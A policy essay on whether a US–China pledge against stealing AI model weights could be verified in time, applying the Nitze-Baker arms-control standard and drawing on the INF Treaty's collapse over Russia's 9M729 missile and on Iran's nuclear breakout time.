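# Irreversible Theft of AI Model Weights and the Meaning of Detecting Violations in Time

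## What "detected in time" means, and why a copied model is different

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. Developers of the most capable models spend months, and vast sums on specialised chips, to produce one such file, but running the model costs far less. Anyone with the file and enough chips can use the model, train it further for their own purposes, or train away its developer's safeguards.

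A thief steals weights by copying them. This is a form of exfiltration, which means moving data out of its owner's systems without permission, whether by a foreign hacker or an employee with a storage device. In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains a new model on the answers of another developer's model, reproducing some of its abilities without accessing its weights.

A no-theft pledge is a state's promise not to steal, or help others steal, AI models or related secrets from another state's companies. The United States and China took two related steps in 2026. In July both signed a statement by twenty-one Asia-Pacific economies on open-source AI that called for respect for intellectual property, according to *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Wu reported in *China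 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, 2026). A general call to respect intellectual property is much weaker than a government's promise not to take another country's models, and an incident channel gives the injured side a place to complain after a theft.

Arms controllers consider a treaty good enough to sign if the injured side would notice a serious breach early enough to do something about it. This standard works poorly for a stolen model, because nobody can take a copy back.

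### The Nitze-Baker standard

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Much of the Senate debate over whether to consent to the treaty concerned Soviet cheating. Paul Nitze, who had led the American negotiators when the talks opened in 1981, told the Foreign Relations Committee what officials meant by effective verification. If the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States had to be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition at the hearings on START, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and added that inspectors and satellites should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not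 present immediate risk to U.S. security".

Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, traced both statements to page 27 of the committee's 1992 report on START, which he had helped prepare as a staff member. The committee quoted Nitze again in 2010 in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, which judged the New START treaty with Russia effectively verifiable. Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, gave the pair its usual name, the Nitze-Baker standard, in *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009). He considered it the closest thing to an official test that anyone had offered.

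Baker's clause addresses an objection from the Reagan years. During the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could catch militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Reagan's officials objected that the Soviet Union might commit violations that posed no military risk but would still harm the United States politically if it let them happen. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for Congress, recounts this history and adds that the 1970s and Reagan-era standards were much the same in practice when officials defended treaties before the Senate.

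Neither standard requires inspectors to find everything. Nitze conceded in a speech to the National Press Club a week after the signing that the Soviets might well hide a missile somewhere on their territory. But he said they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to fire them or maintain the necessary bases without American intelligence noticing, and that a force without these things would have little military value. The speech is preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He told senators the same, and added, according to the press clipping *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, that a secret force would become less reliable each year. The regime therefore depended on detecting the activity that would make a hidden missile usable, rather than on finding the missile itself, and this distinction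 matters when the hidden object is a file.

### The test as an inequality

Nitze's sentence contains three intervals. The time to detect runs from the start of the violation to the moment the injured side knows of it. The time to respond runs from that moment until the response takes effect. The time to benefit runs from the start of the violation until the violator has gained something that matters. Detection is in time when

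$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{benefit}}$$

In an invented example, a state that has promised not to build a certain kind of missile secretly builds 50 a year. The missiles would change the military balance once there were 150, so the state's time to benefit is 36 months. The other side finds the factory after 12 months and needs another 18 to put its own missiles back into the field. Its response therefore arrives at 30 months, when the violator has 125 missiles and is still six months from benefiting.

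Changing the numbers in this example can easily make the test fail. If the factory had stayed hidden for 20 months, the response would have come at month 38, two months late. If the violator had built 100 missiles a year, it would have reached 150 in 18 months. The response also takes 18 months, so even detection on the first day would have been too late. If it had built only five a year, the balance would have held for three decades and nobody would have had a reason to object under Nitze's definition, but Baker's addition covers this case.

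Much depends on the figure of 150, and Ford pointed out that it falls almost to zero when the agreed limit is zero and everyone else has kept to it. He argued that a secret extra 30 warheads would not upend the balance if China already had 200 to 300, but that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons the first one would matter immediately. Model weights resemble the second case, because a thief needs only one complete copy and does not have to build up slowly to a significant number.

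The inequality also has no term for what the response achieves, only for how long it takes. In the missile example, the injured side could cancel the violator's advantage by rebuilding the weapons it had given up. If it had torn down its factories and lost its engineers, detection would come just as early and protests and sanctions could follow within weeks, but the violator would still have its 150 missiles with nothing on the other side to balance them. Detection is therefore in time only if at least one available response removes the benefit. If none does, the time to respond is infinite, and the inequality fails however short the time to detect.

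American negotiators understood this and prepared the response in advance. Under New START, the United States kept warheads in storage and room on its missiles to load them, and Pentagon witnesses offered this reserve as their answer to any serious Russian violation. Woolf notes that an assessment that a treaty is verifiable does not establish that the United States can or would respond to a breach. In the 1970s and 1980s, many analysts believed that it would lack either the weapons or the will to respond, however good the monitoring was.

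### "After detection—what?"

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made that objection before the INF Treaty existed. When he wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the proposed ban on nuclear tests dominated the debate and most of the effort went into instruments for detecting secret explosions. He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not also fear the consequences. He discussed four: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

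Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the article at length. Iklé expected little of world opinion, which he called "so impotent" because its memory is so short. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and that the injured government might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more. He did not think they would last without military measures behind them.

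Iklé divided military measures into restorative and punitive responses. A restorative response puts both sides where they would have been with no agreement, because the injured side now tests or builds as the violator did. Iklé thought relying on restoration was flawed because a government that expects nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". It gains if the violation goes undetected, and if caught it is no worse off than before it signed. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off. The injured side concludes from the breach that it is dealing with an aggressor, gives up negotiated restraint and spends heavily on arms, so the violator has to reckon with losing ground in the long run. This threat deters better, but carrying it out requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", a larger defence budget and the danger of a faster arms race.

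Forty years later, Roberts checked this pessimism against the record. He counted nine changes since 1961, including more than 30 new arms-control measures that the United States had joined, standing bodies to hear complaints, better-designed sanctions, and a formal role for the UN Security Council in enforcement. Although the tools had improved greatly, he found few cases in which anyone had brought a determined violator back into compliance, apart from those where the regime itself had changed, and he concluded that the problem had hardly changed.

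Iklé had required evidence of a breach that the public would see as "authoritative and impartial", and Roberts showed how hard such evidence had become to provide. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and failed to persuade many of its own allies. A company that finds its weights on somebody else's server faces a similar difficulty, because it must show who put them there and on whose orders. For a pledge between states, the time needed to detect a violation therefore has to include the time needed to establish who was responsible.

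Roberts also observes that the United States, which had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, did not want the restorative response of rebuilding its arsenal when it learned that Moscow was violating the convention that bans them. According to the Senate committee, Washington could do little beyond publishing the evidence and preparing its defences. The committee added that publicity damaged Soviet prestige and that Moscow "eventually" dismantled or converted its huge network of laboratories and factories. But Russia is also Roberts's example of his exception for a change of regime, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to publicity rather than the Soviet collapse. In either case, the remedy was to close buildings, which outsiders can check to some extent.

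The test that most plainly includes a remedy comes from Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009. In The Foreign Service Journal, DeSutter (2009) argued that an agreement can fairly be called effectively verifiable only if it meets three conditions. The United States and its allies must be able to detect and confirm violations better than the other parties can hide them. The treaty must meet American needs, given the other parties' record of compliance and what a violation would do. And there must be remedies that governments could take "in a timely fashion to reverse the damage". In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, which criticises the treaty, DeSutter (2010) described the worst bargain as one with poor detection, a habitual violator, tight limits on American freedom of action and little capacity to deny the violator its gains. She thought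 it would be even worse to overlook poor verification, since a government that believes a threat has gone stops working on other defences against it.

She wrote that if effective verification is out of reach, it is best to say so, and that the United States may still sign the agreement where it serves U.S. interests. A no-theft pledge could therefore fail her third question and still be worth having, but its supporters could not defend it in the language of the INF Treaty.

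### The case that no response can undo a theft

The thesis to test is that verifying a no-theft pledge can support retaliation, compensation and better security, but never prevention. The strongest version of this thesis rests on the nature of model weights.

When a thief copies a model's weights, the owner's copy stays intact, so the owner can't discover the theft by noticing that something is missing. The stolen copy performs exactly as the original does, and the thief can make more copies from it. No later act can restore the owner's exclusive possession. American inspectors could watch Soviet crews destroy missiles and then count what remained. But a government that agreed to delete a stolen model could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a hidden disk, and no inspection that states would accept could rule this out.

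The thesis faces two objections. The first is that restoration, in Iklé's sense, means returning to the situation without an agreement, in which the injured state would also have been free to steal. It could resume its own spying the day it discovered the breach. That would formally count as restoration, and between two equally advanced rivals it might even be fair. But the most likely victim is the country with the better models, and it would gain little from being free to steal from a country that is behind.

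The other reply is that money can compensate for a commercial loss. If the only harm from the theft were that the developer lost customers, a payment equal to the thief's profit would satisfy Nitze's definition quite well. This limits the thesis, which is strongest where the thief gains a military or strategic benefit, such as the ability to find flaws in other countries' software, and where no payment would make the owner's government indifferent to who holds the model.

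Granted all that, the thesis may still fail at three points.

A theft may still be detected in time if the copy is not yet complete. A large file takes time to move, and part of a set of weights does not work as a model. An owner who notices the transfer and cuts the connection halfway denies the thief the benefit in the sense Nitze meant. The time available depends on how fast the weights can be copied and what the owner does to slow the copying. Baker's patterns of marginal violations may also matter, since a thief usually has to take smaller steps first, such as probing servers or recruiting an employee, and each step is evidence about whether a state is keeping its promise.

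It may also fail between the theft and the first use. Nitze argued that possessing hidden missiles without testing, trained crews and bases did not amount to a military capability. Running a model similarly takes chips and power, and a thief who is short of these needs longer to benefit from the file than to copy it. The analogy is limited because a missile that nobody can flight-test becomes less trustworthy with age, while a file works as well after five years as on the first day. But the model goes out of date as developers release better ones, so a long enough delay removes much of the benefit even if nobody recovers the copy.

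The prospect of consequences may also deter the theft altogether. The Senate committee remarked that Nitze's definition leaves out deterrence, although the most effective verification dissuades the other side from cheating in the first place. Nitze had mentioned deterrence in his Press Club speech, though. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 study, combines in one framework two ways that verification can deter evasion, which are raising the chance of detection and lowering what the evasion is worth to the evader.

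Some simple arithmetic, again with invented quantities, shows what irreversibility does to that calculation. Let G be what the violator gains if the violation stands, p the chance that the injured side detects it, and P the cost of any punishment on top of restoration. Assume that the violator weighs average outcomes and that a response always follows detection. Where a response can cancel the gain, the violator keeps G only if it escapes notice, and cheating does not pay when

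$$P > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G$$

With P at zero the condition can never hold unless detection is certain, which is Iklé's "tails we're even" in symbols. Where nothing can cancel the gain, the violator keeps G in either case, and the condition becomes

$$P > \frac{G}{p}$$

The second threshold is always higher than the first by exactly G. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the punishment has to exceed the gain in the missile case and twice the gain in the case of theft. At 90 per cent, it has to exceed only about a ninth of the gain to deter the missile builder, but still has to be larger than the whole gain to deter the thief. Better monitoring can reduce the punishment needed to deter a reversible violation towards zero, but it can never reduce the punishment needed to deter the theft of a model below the model's full value to the thief. Iklé's warning also still applies that a government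 will not be deterred if it thinks that it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

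## The INF missile treaty, where the injured side could rearm

Nitze defined effective verification while defending the INF Treaty, and a ban on missiles fits his definition well. A state that breaks the ban has to design a missile, flight-test it, build it in numbers and train soldiers to fire it, which takes years. The injured side can respond by building the same weapon. Both conditions held when Russia broke the treaty. About five years before Russia deployed the missile, American officials told Congress they suspected a violation, but the United States did not send a comparable weapon overseas until more than seven years after the deployment.

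### What the treaty banned and what inspectors could see

The treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc after a rocket launches them, and cruise missiles, which fly under power. Missiles fired from ships and aircraft stayed legal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

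The verification articles, reproduced in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), required each government to list every missile, launcher and base in the banned class as of 1 November 1987, update the list every six months, and notify the other when it moved or destroyed anything on it. Inspectors checked the first lists on site and watched the destruction. They could also make 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Utah. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, heard complaints.

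Inspectors could visit only the listed sites, and their right to visit ended in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. After that, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

The INF treaty banned flight tests and production, so a state could violate it with a single test flight, long before it had a force that could threaten anyone. That gave the other side time to respond. At a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019), DeSutter compared arms-control agreements to lines in the sand and said that the better ones draw the line as far as possible from whatever a country most needs to protect.

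### Seventy-two missiles missing from the lists

The gap in the lists caused trouble within two years. The treaty named the SS-23, a mobile Soviet missile, for destruction. Moscow declared 200 of them at the signing and 239 when the treaty took effect, and it destroyed the last of these on 27 October 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own. American officials inquired and learned that the Soviet Union had given 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria about two years before signing the treaty. Those 72 missiles were nearly a quarter of all the SS-23s then known.

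Inspectors had correctly counted what Moscow declared. Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained in *The SS-23 Issue* that American agencies had too little information even to suspect the transfers. He thought Washington would have stayed "totally in the dark" if the governments of Eastern Europe had not opened up.

Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, since the transfers came before the treaty was signed and the three recipients were not parties to it. Washington answered that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because the two sides had meant to declare and destroy every SS-23. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), Germany and the Czech Republic later destroyed theirs, and the United States secured the destruction of the parts that would have let the remaining missiles carry nuclear warheads.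 But Bulgaria and Slovakia, with fewer than ten missiles each, were still refusing to give them up seven years after the discovery.

The missiles were detected 27 months after the treaty was signed. The delay did little harm because the force was small and the Soviet alliance was breaking up. The United States could also still ask for those specific missiles to be destroyed. If the owner of an AI model learns 27 months late that it was stolen, the owner cannot know how many copies exist, and so cannot know how many to ask to have destroyed.

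### A missile tested in two halves

The treaty ended over the 9M729, a cruise missile from Russia's Novator design bureau. Daniel Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had hidden it (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*).

Since missiles for ships and aircraft were legal, the treaty let each side test them on land from fixed launchers used only for tests. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as it might have tested a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly to a banned range from a mobile launcher.

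The treaty's drafters had partly foreseen this. They defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, regardless of how far it flew in a particular test, and they applied the limits to every missile of the same type. The short flights from the mobile launcher were therefore violations too if both kinds of test involved the same missile, but analysts took years to show that they did. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told a House committee in 2015 that American intelligence had seen the cruise-missile tests in 2008 and had considered that the weapon might be naval or air-launched. She said the government "simply did not know until later in the test series" that the missile was ground-launched.

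Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, which pieced them together from official statements and press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development of the 9M729 |
| 2008 | Cruise-missile tests begin at the Kapustin Yar range |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells members of Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
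| January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publishes its finding that Russia is in violation |
| 2015 | By this year Russia has finished its flight-test programme |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission discusses the dispute without progress |
| December 2016 | Russia moves a 9M729 unit from the test range to an operational base |
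| December 2017 | The United States announces economic measures and research on a missile of its own |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice; Russia suspends too |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty lapses |

Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet about the violation to protect the New START treaty, which the Senate had debated in 2010. DeSutter said she was "chagrined" that nobody had raised the violation with Moscow between 2010 and 2013. The Congressional Research Service thought it likely that analysts needed more than a few launches to be confident. That explains the delay up to late 2011 better than the delay over the next eighteen months, when officials were worried enough to brief Congress but had still not confronted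 Russia.

### Denial and counter-accusation

Russian officials complained about the treaty well before the Americans raised the 9M729 missile. Their defence minister asked his American counterpart in 2005 how the United States would view a Russian withdrawal, according to Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian compliance and the U.S. policy response*. In 2007 President Putin proposed extending the ban worldwide, because other states were building missiles that Russia could not.

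Russia denied the violation throughout. At first its officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant, though Washington had given them the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved. Washington published very little, and State Department officials told Ryan (2017, *After the INF Treaty*) that they were protecting their intelligence sources. When the United States made the missile's name public in late 2017, Moscow conceded that the 9M729 existed and said it was an improved version of a legal short-range missile, with a maximum range of less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed a canister for the missile and offered to demonstrate the missile's range if the Americans gave a demonstration of their own. The Americans refused, saying that an inspection could not establish the missile's range and that they would accept only its destruction.

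Evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that the 9M729 can fly farther than Russia claimed. An unnamed military source said that one fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times Russia's stated maximum, according to The Star's *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reported that analysts had reviewed images of debris bearing the missile's designation, and that a Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since late August, though Kyiv has an interest in the story.

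Moscow also accused the United States of three violations. It said that the rockets used as targets in American missile-defence tests were banned missiles, and that long-range armed drones were in effect cruise missiles. Its strongest complaint was about the missile-defence base in Romania, which uses the Mk-41 launcher. On ships, the Mk-41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as defensive interceptors. The United States replied that the land version could not fire Tomahawks without changes, including new software. Ryan judged that Russia had definitely broken the treaty if the press reports were accurate, and that the United States had an "unintended and untested" capability that brought it very close to doing the same. Alexander Vershbow, a former NATO deputy secretary general, told the House hearing that the allies had seen the American evidence and did not accept the Russian charges.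 The charges still took up time. When the Special Verification Commission met in 2016, for the first time since 2003, each side presented its grievances and neither changed its position.

### Was detection in time?

The United States took about three years from the first tests in 2008 to conclude that something was wrong, and six to say so publicly. Russia sent its first unit to an operational base in December 2016. Detection therefore came five years before deployment, or two and a half years if dated from the public announcement.

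Whether five years was enough depends on how long a response would have taken. The Pentagon started research on ground-launched missiles in December 2017, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Strategic Mid-Range Fires (SMRF) System* (2023) gives the reported delivery date of the first prototype of the new Typhon launcher as 2 December 2022, five years later. At the same pace, a programme started in late 2011 would have produced its first launcher in late 2016, just as the first Russian unit left the test range. The comparison is crude, because the 2017 research covered several concepts and a government in a hurry might have moved faster. It also leaves out a legal constraint, since the treaty allowed the United States to do research but not to flight-test a banned missile without first withdrawing, which required six months' notice.

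Whether detection came in time also depends on what Russia gained, and when. In early 2017 James Mattis, the incoming defense secretary, said the violation would give Russia no "significant military advantage". Ryan cited reports of two battalions with about four launchers each, and by 2019 American officials were telling allies of four battalions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. About sixteen launchers did not overturn the balance in Europe, so by Nitze's standard detection was in time. Coats described a different benefit, keeping the United States bound by the treaty while Russia quietly built its force. Russia had that advantage from the first test until August 2019, and detection did not cut it short until the United States left the treaty.

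For most of that period, the lack of a decision held up the American response. The Obama administration spent its remaining years in talks to bring Russia back into compliance. The Trump administration spent 2017 reviewing the policy and most of 2018 still trying to save the treaty. Waiting was defensible, since leaving would free Russia to build the banned missiles openly, but Moscow had no reason to hurry. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, published six months before the American finding, called the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes" and urged governments to deal with them quickly.

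### The American return to ground-launched missiles

Once the treaty had lapsed, the technical work of rearming went quickly. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days later, the United States flew a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres. The Typhon launcher fires the Tomahawk and the SM-6, both of which the Navy already used. The treaty did not cover missiles launched at sea, so American factories had kept making missiles that the Army could fire from trucks, and the United States did not have to rebuild the banned class from nothing.

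The Army fired a Tomahawk from its new Typhon battery in 2023 and sent the system to the northern Philippines for an exercise in April 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Sends Once-Barred Missiles to Philippines Exercise* (2024) reported two active batteries and three more to come. The first deployment came nearly ten years after the public finding against Russia, and it was far from the Russian battalions. Trump had cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation when he announced the withdrawal, and China was never a party to the treaty.

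The response in Europe has been even slower, partly by choice. In June 2019 NATO ministers said the alliance "will not mirror what Russia does", and Vershbow argued that it could offset the 9M729 by adapting existing programmes. If he was right, the injured side did not need to rebuild the banned weapon, and the delay matters less. But Washington and Berlin later decided that they did want such missiles in Europe. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced a temporary deployment of Typhon to Germany. Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had effectively shelved the plan by May 2026. In July Chancellor Merz said Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them itself, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Großwald's *Pistorius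 and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) reported that internal German documents put the arrival of the first one in 2031.

Iklé objected to restorative responses because a cheat who gets caught at worst breaks even. Russia came out ahead. It had its missile in service more than seven years before the United States first sent a counterpart abroad, and it had used the missile in a war before any such American launcher was stationed in Germany.

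## Iran's nuclear programme, where warning time was measured and the knowledge stayed

Nuclear safeguards specify how much warning is needed, which the INF Treaty never did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, has long set fixed times for detecting the loss of fixed amounts of nuclear material. In 2015 diplomats designed an agreement with Iran around a year's warning. Iran's programme also resembles the theft of a model more closely than missiles do, because part of what Iran gained by exceeding the agreement's limits was skill, which inspectors cannot remove.

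### Kilograms and days

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The standard text for these inspections states their objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and adds that the risk of early detection should deter diversion. It does not define "timely" or "significant". Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that technical advisers proposed figures for both in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines.

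A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the variety of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, under 5 per cent of most reactor fuel and about 90 per cent of the uranium in weapons. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

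Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn such material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the weapon. They exclude transport and final assembly. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary stated that the time allowed for detection should roughly match conversion time, and set three goals.

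| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same in pure compounds or fresh mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2022 edition keeps the quantities and conversion times, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. It defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on a state's path to a bomb, and the IAEA now decides state by state how often to check. Even in 2001, the agency could allow itself more time in countries where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activity.

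Cochran, who wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the figures were badly matched. From wartime shipping records he worked out that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so he thought seven to ten days was about right for a state starting with metal. But a one-month detection goal would then let a cheating state finish before anyone noticed. He also thought either period was far too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff would hardly have time to write their report, and its board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, before the parts were ready. He added that inspectors visited less often than the goals required because the agency was short of money and member states resisted.

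He also thought the significant quantities were about eight times too large. His organisation estimated that a 20-kiloton bomb takes 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium if its makers have little technical skill, and 5 kilograms if they have a lot.

The one-month goal fails the Nitze-Baker standard even if inspectors always meet it, because it leaves no time to respond. Inspectors could visit more often, but governments would still need months to agree on what to do. The negotiators of the Iran deal instead made a bomb slower to build.

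### A year's warning

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. American officials measured the danger by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time depends on the number and quality of Iran's centrifuges and on how far it has already enriched the uranium it feeds into them.

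The enrichment level of the starting uranium matters so much because it determines how much material a plant still has to remove. At 90 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 are contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium. To produce that without losing any uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 3,500 kilograms of other uranium if it starts from natural uranium, about 650 kilograms if it starts from uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, and only 14 kilograms if it starts from 60 per cent. The centrifuges' work does not fall in exact proportion to these amounts, but nearly all of it is done by the time the uranium reaches 60 per cent.

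The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action limited Iran's centrifuges and capped its uranium stockpile at 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 per cent. That stockpile would have held less than half the uranium-235 needed for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits meant that Iran would have needed at least a year to make the material for one weapon at its declared plants, and they were meant to keep that time at a year or more for at least ten years. American intelligence agencies thought that designing and building the rest of the weapon would also take a year, and that Iran could do this while it made the material.

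Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under Obama, wrote in 2022 that the year of warning was meant to allow time "to generate an international response". An earlier version of the Congressional Research Service paper quotes him, along with a State Department official who said the figure also helped in "selling it politically". The figure assumed that Iran would use plants the inspectors already watched, which was a serious gap because American officials thought a secret plant more likely. They and the IAEA expressed confidence that they would detect an attempt by either route, and neither has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment.

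President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the monitoring that the agreement had added. In September 2021 Albright and Burkhard, in *Iran's Recent, Irreversible Nuclear Advances*, put breakout time at about a month. In March 2022 a State Department official put it as low as one week. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was "probably less than one week", well under the old one-month goal for detection.

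Iran still had no bomb. The State Department estimated in April 2022 that the remaining work to build one would take about a year, while General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that it would take "several months". An American intelligence assessment in 2025 found that Iran was not building a weapon. But the lost year of breakout time had removed most of the margin that the agreement's defenders had relied on.

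The agency had little trouble detecting violations at the declared plants, and it reported the first breaches of the agreement's limits within weeks. Britain, France and Germany opened the agreement's formal dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. The bombing came in June 2025, nearly six years after the first report. As with the Russian missile, governments knew about the breach and spent years deciding what to do, though in this case the United States, the strongest party on the other side, had already left the agreement.

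### What dismantling could not remove

The three European governments known as the E3 said in 2020 that they had opened the dispute because some of Iran's steps had "irreversible consequences". In 2021, during talks on reviving the agreement, they said that Iran had begun making uranium metal in a laboratory and enriching to 60 per cent, and that these steps brought "irreversible nuclear weapons-related knowledge gains". In June 2022 the E3 told the IAEA's board that the more such knowledge Iran accumulated, the harder it would be to return to the agreement. The phrase about irreversible gains appears again in a later joint statement published by the German Foreign Office.

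The knowledge Iran gained is practical. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) describes how Iran fed uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent into advanced centrifuges at its Natanz pilot plant. It had never before fed any plant with material above 5 per cent. Its engineers learned how to set up equipment for smaller flows of more highly enriched uranium. By making uranium metal, they also learned a step that any uranium bomb requires.

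*Iran's Nuclear Progress*, by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), distinguished the steps Iran could reverse from the knowledge it would keep. Iran could dilute its surplus uranium or ship it abroad, and dismantle the extra centrifuges. A quick return to the limits would then restore the twelve-month breakout time. But the longer Iran went on, the more it learned about running advanced machines, and the harder it would be to restore the twelve months without changing the agreement's terms. State Department officials later concluded that a return to the old limits would give less than a year. In *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, attributed this to the experience Iran had gained, without which it would probably have used less efficient centrifuges in a breakout.

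It is harder to say how much of the year was permanently lost. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that breakout would take only five to six months if Iran stored its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them. That figure reflects hardware as well as skill, since stored machines can go back into service, and destroying them would have lengthened the breakout time. No public estimate isolates the effect of skill, and the Europeans had a reason to stress it because they wanted Iran back in the agreement quickly. Even so, the Institute's estimate implies that removing the uranium and storing the machines would have extended the warning time from a few weeks to several months, while Iran's engineers kept what they had learned.

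IAEA inspectors keep an unbroken record of what a state has made and where it is, which they call continuity of knowledge. In November 2024 the IAEA's director general reported that the agency had lost this record for part of Iran's programme, because Iran had not applied the agreement's monitoring for almost three years and nine months. The E3 had warned in 2022 that inspectors lacked data on the manufacture of centrifuges and their components. Inspectors who do not know how many centrifuges a state has built cannot confirm that it has dismantled them all.

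### What the bombs destroyed

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026. Most targets were conventional military ones, though Israel hit several significant nuclear facilities. In 2026 American and Iranian officials said Iran had not resumed enrichment.

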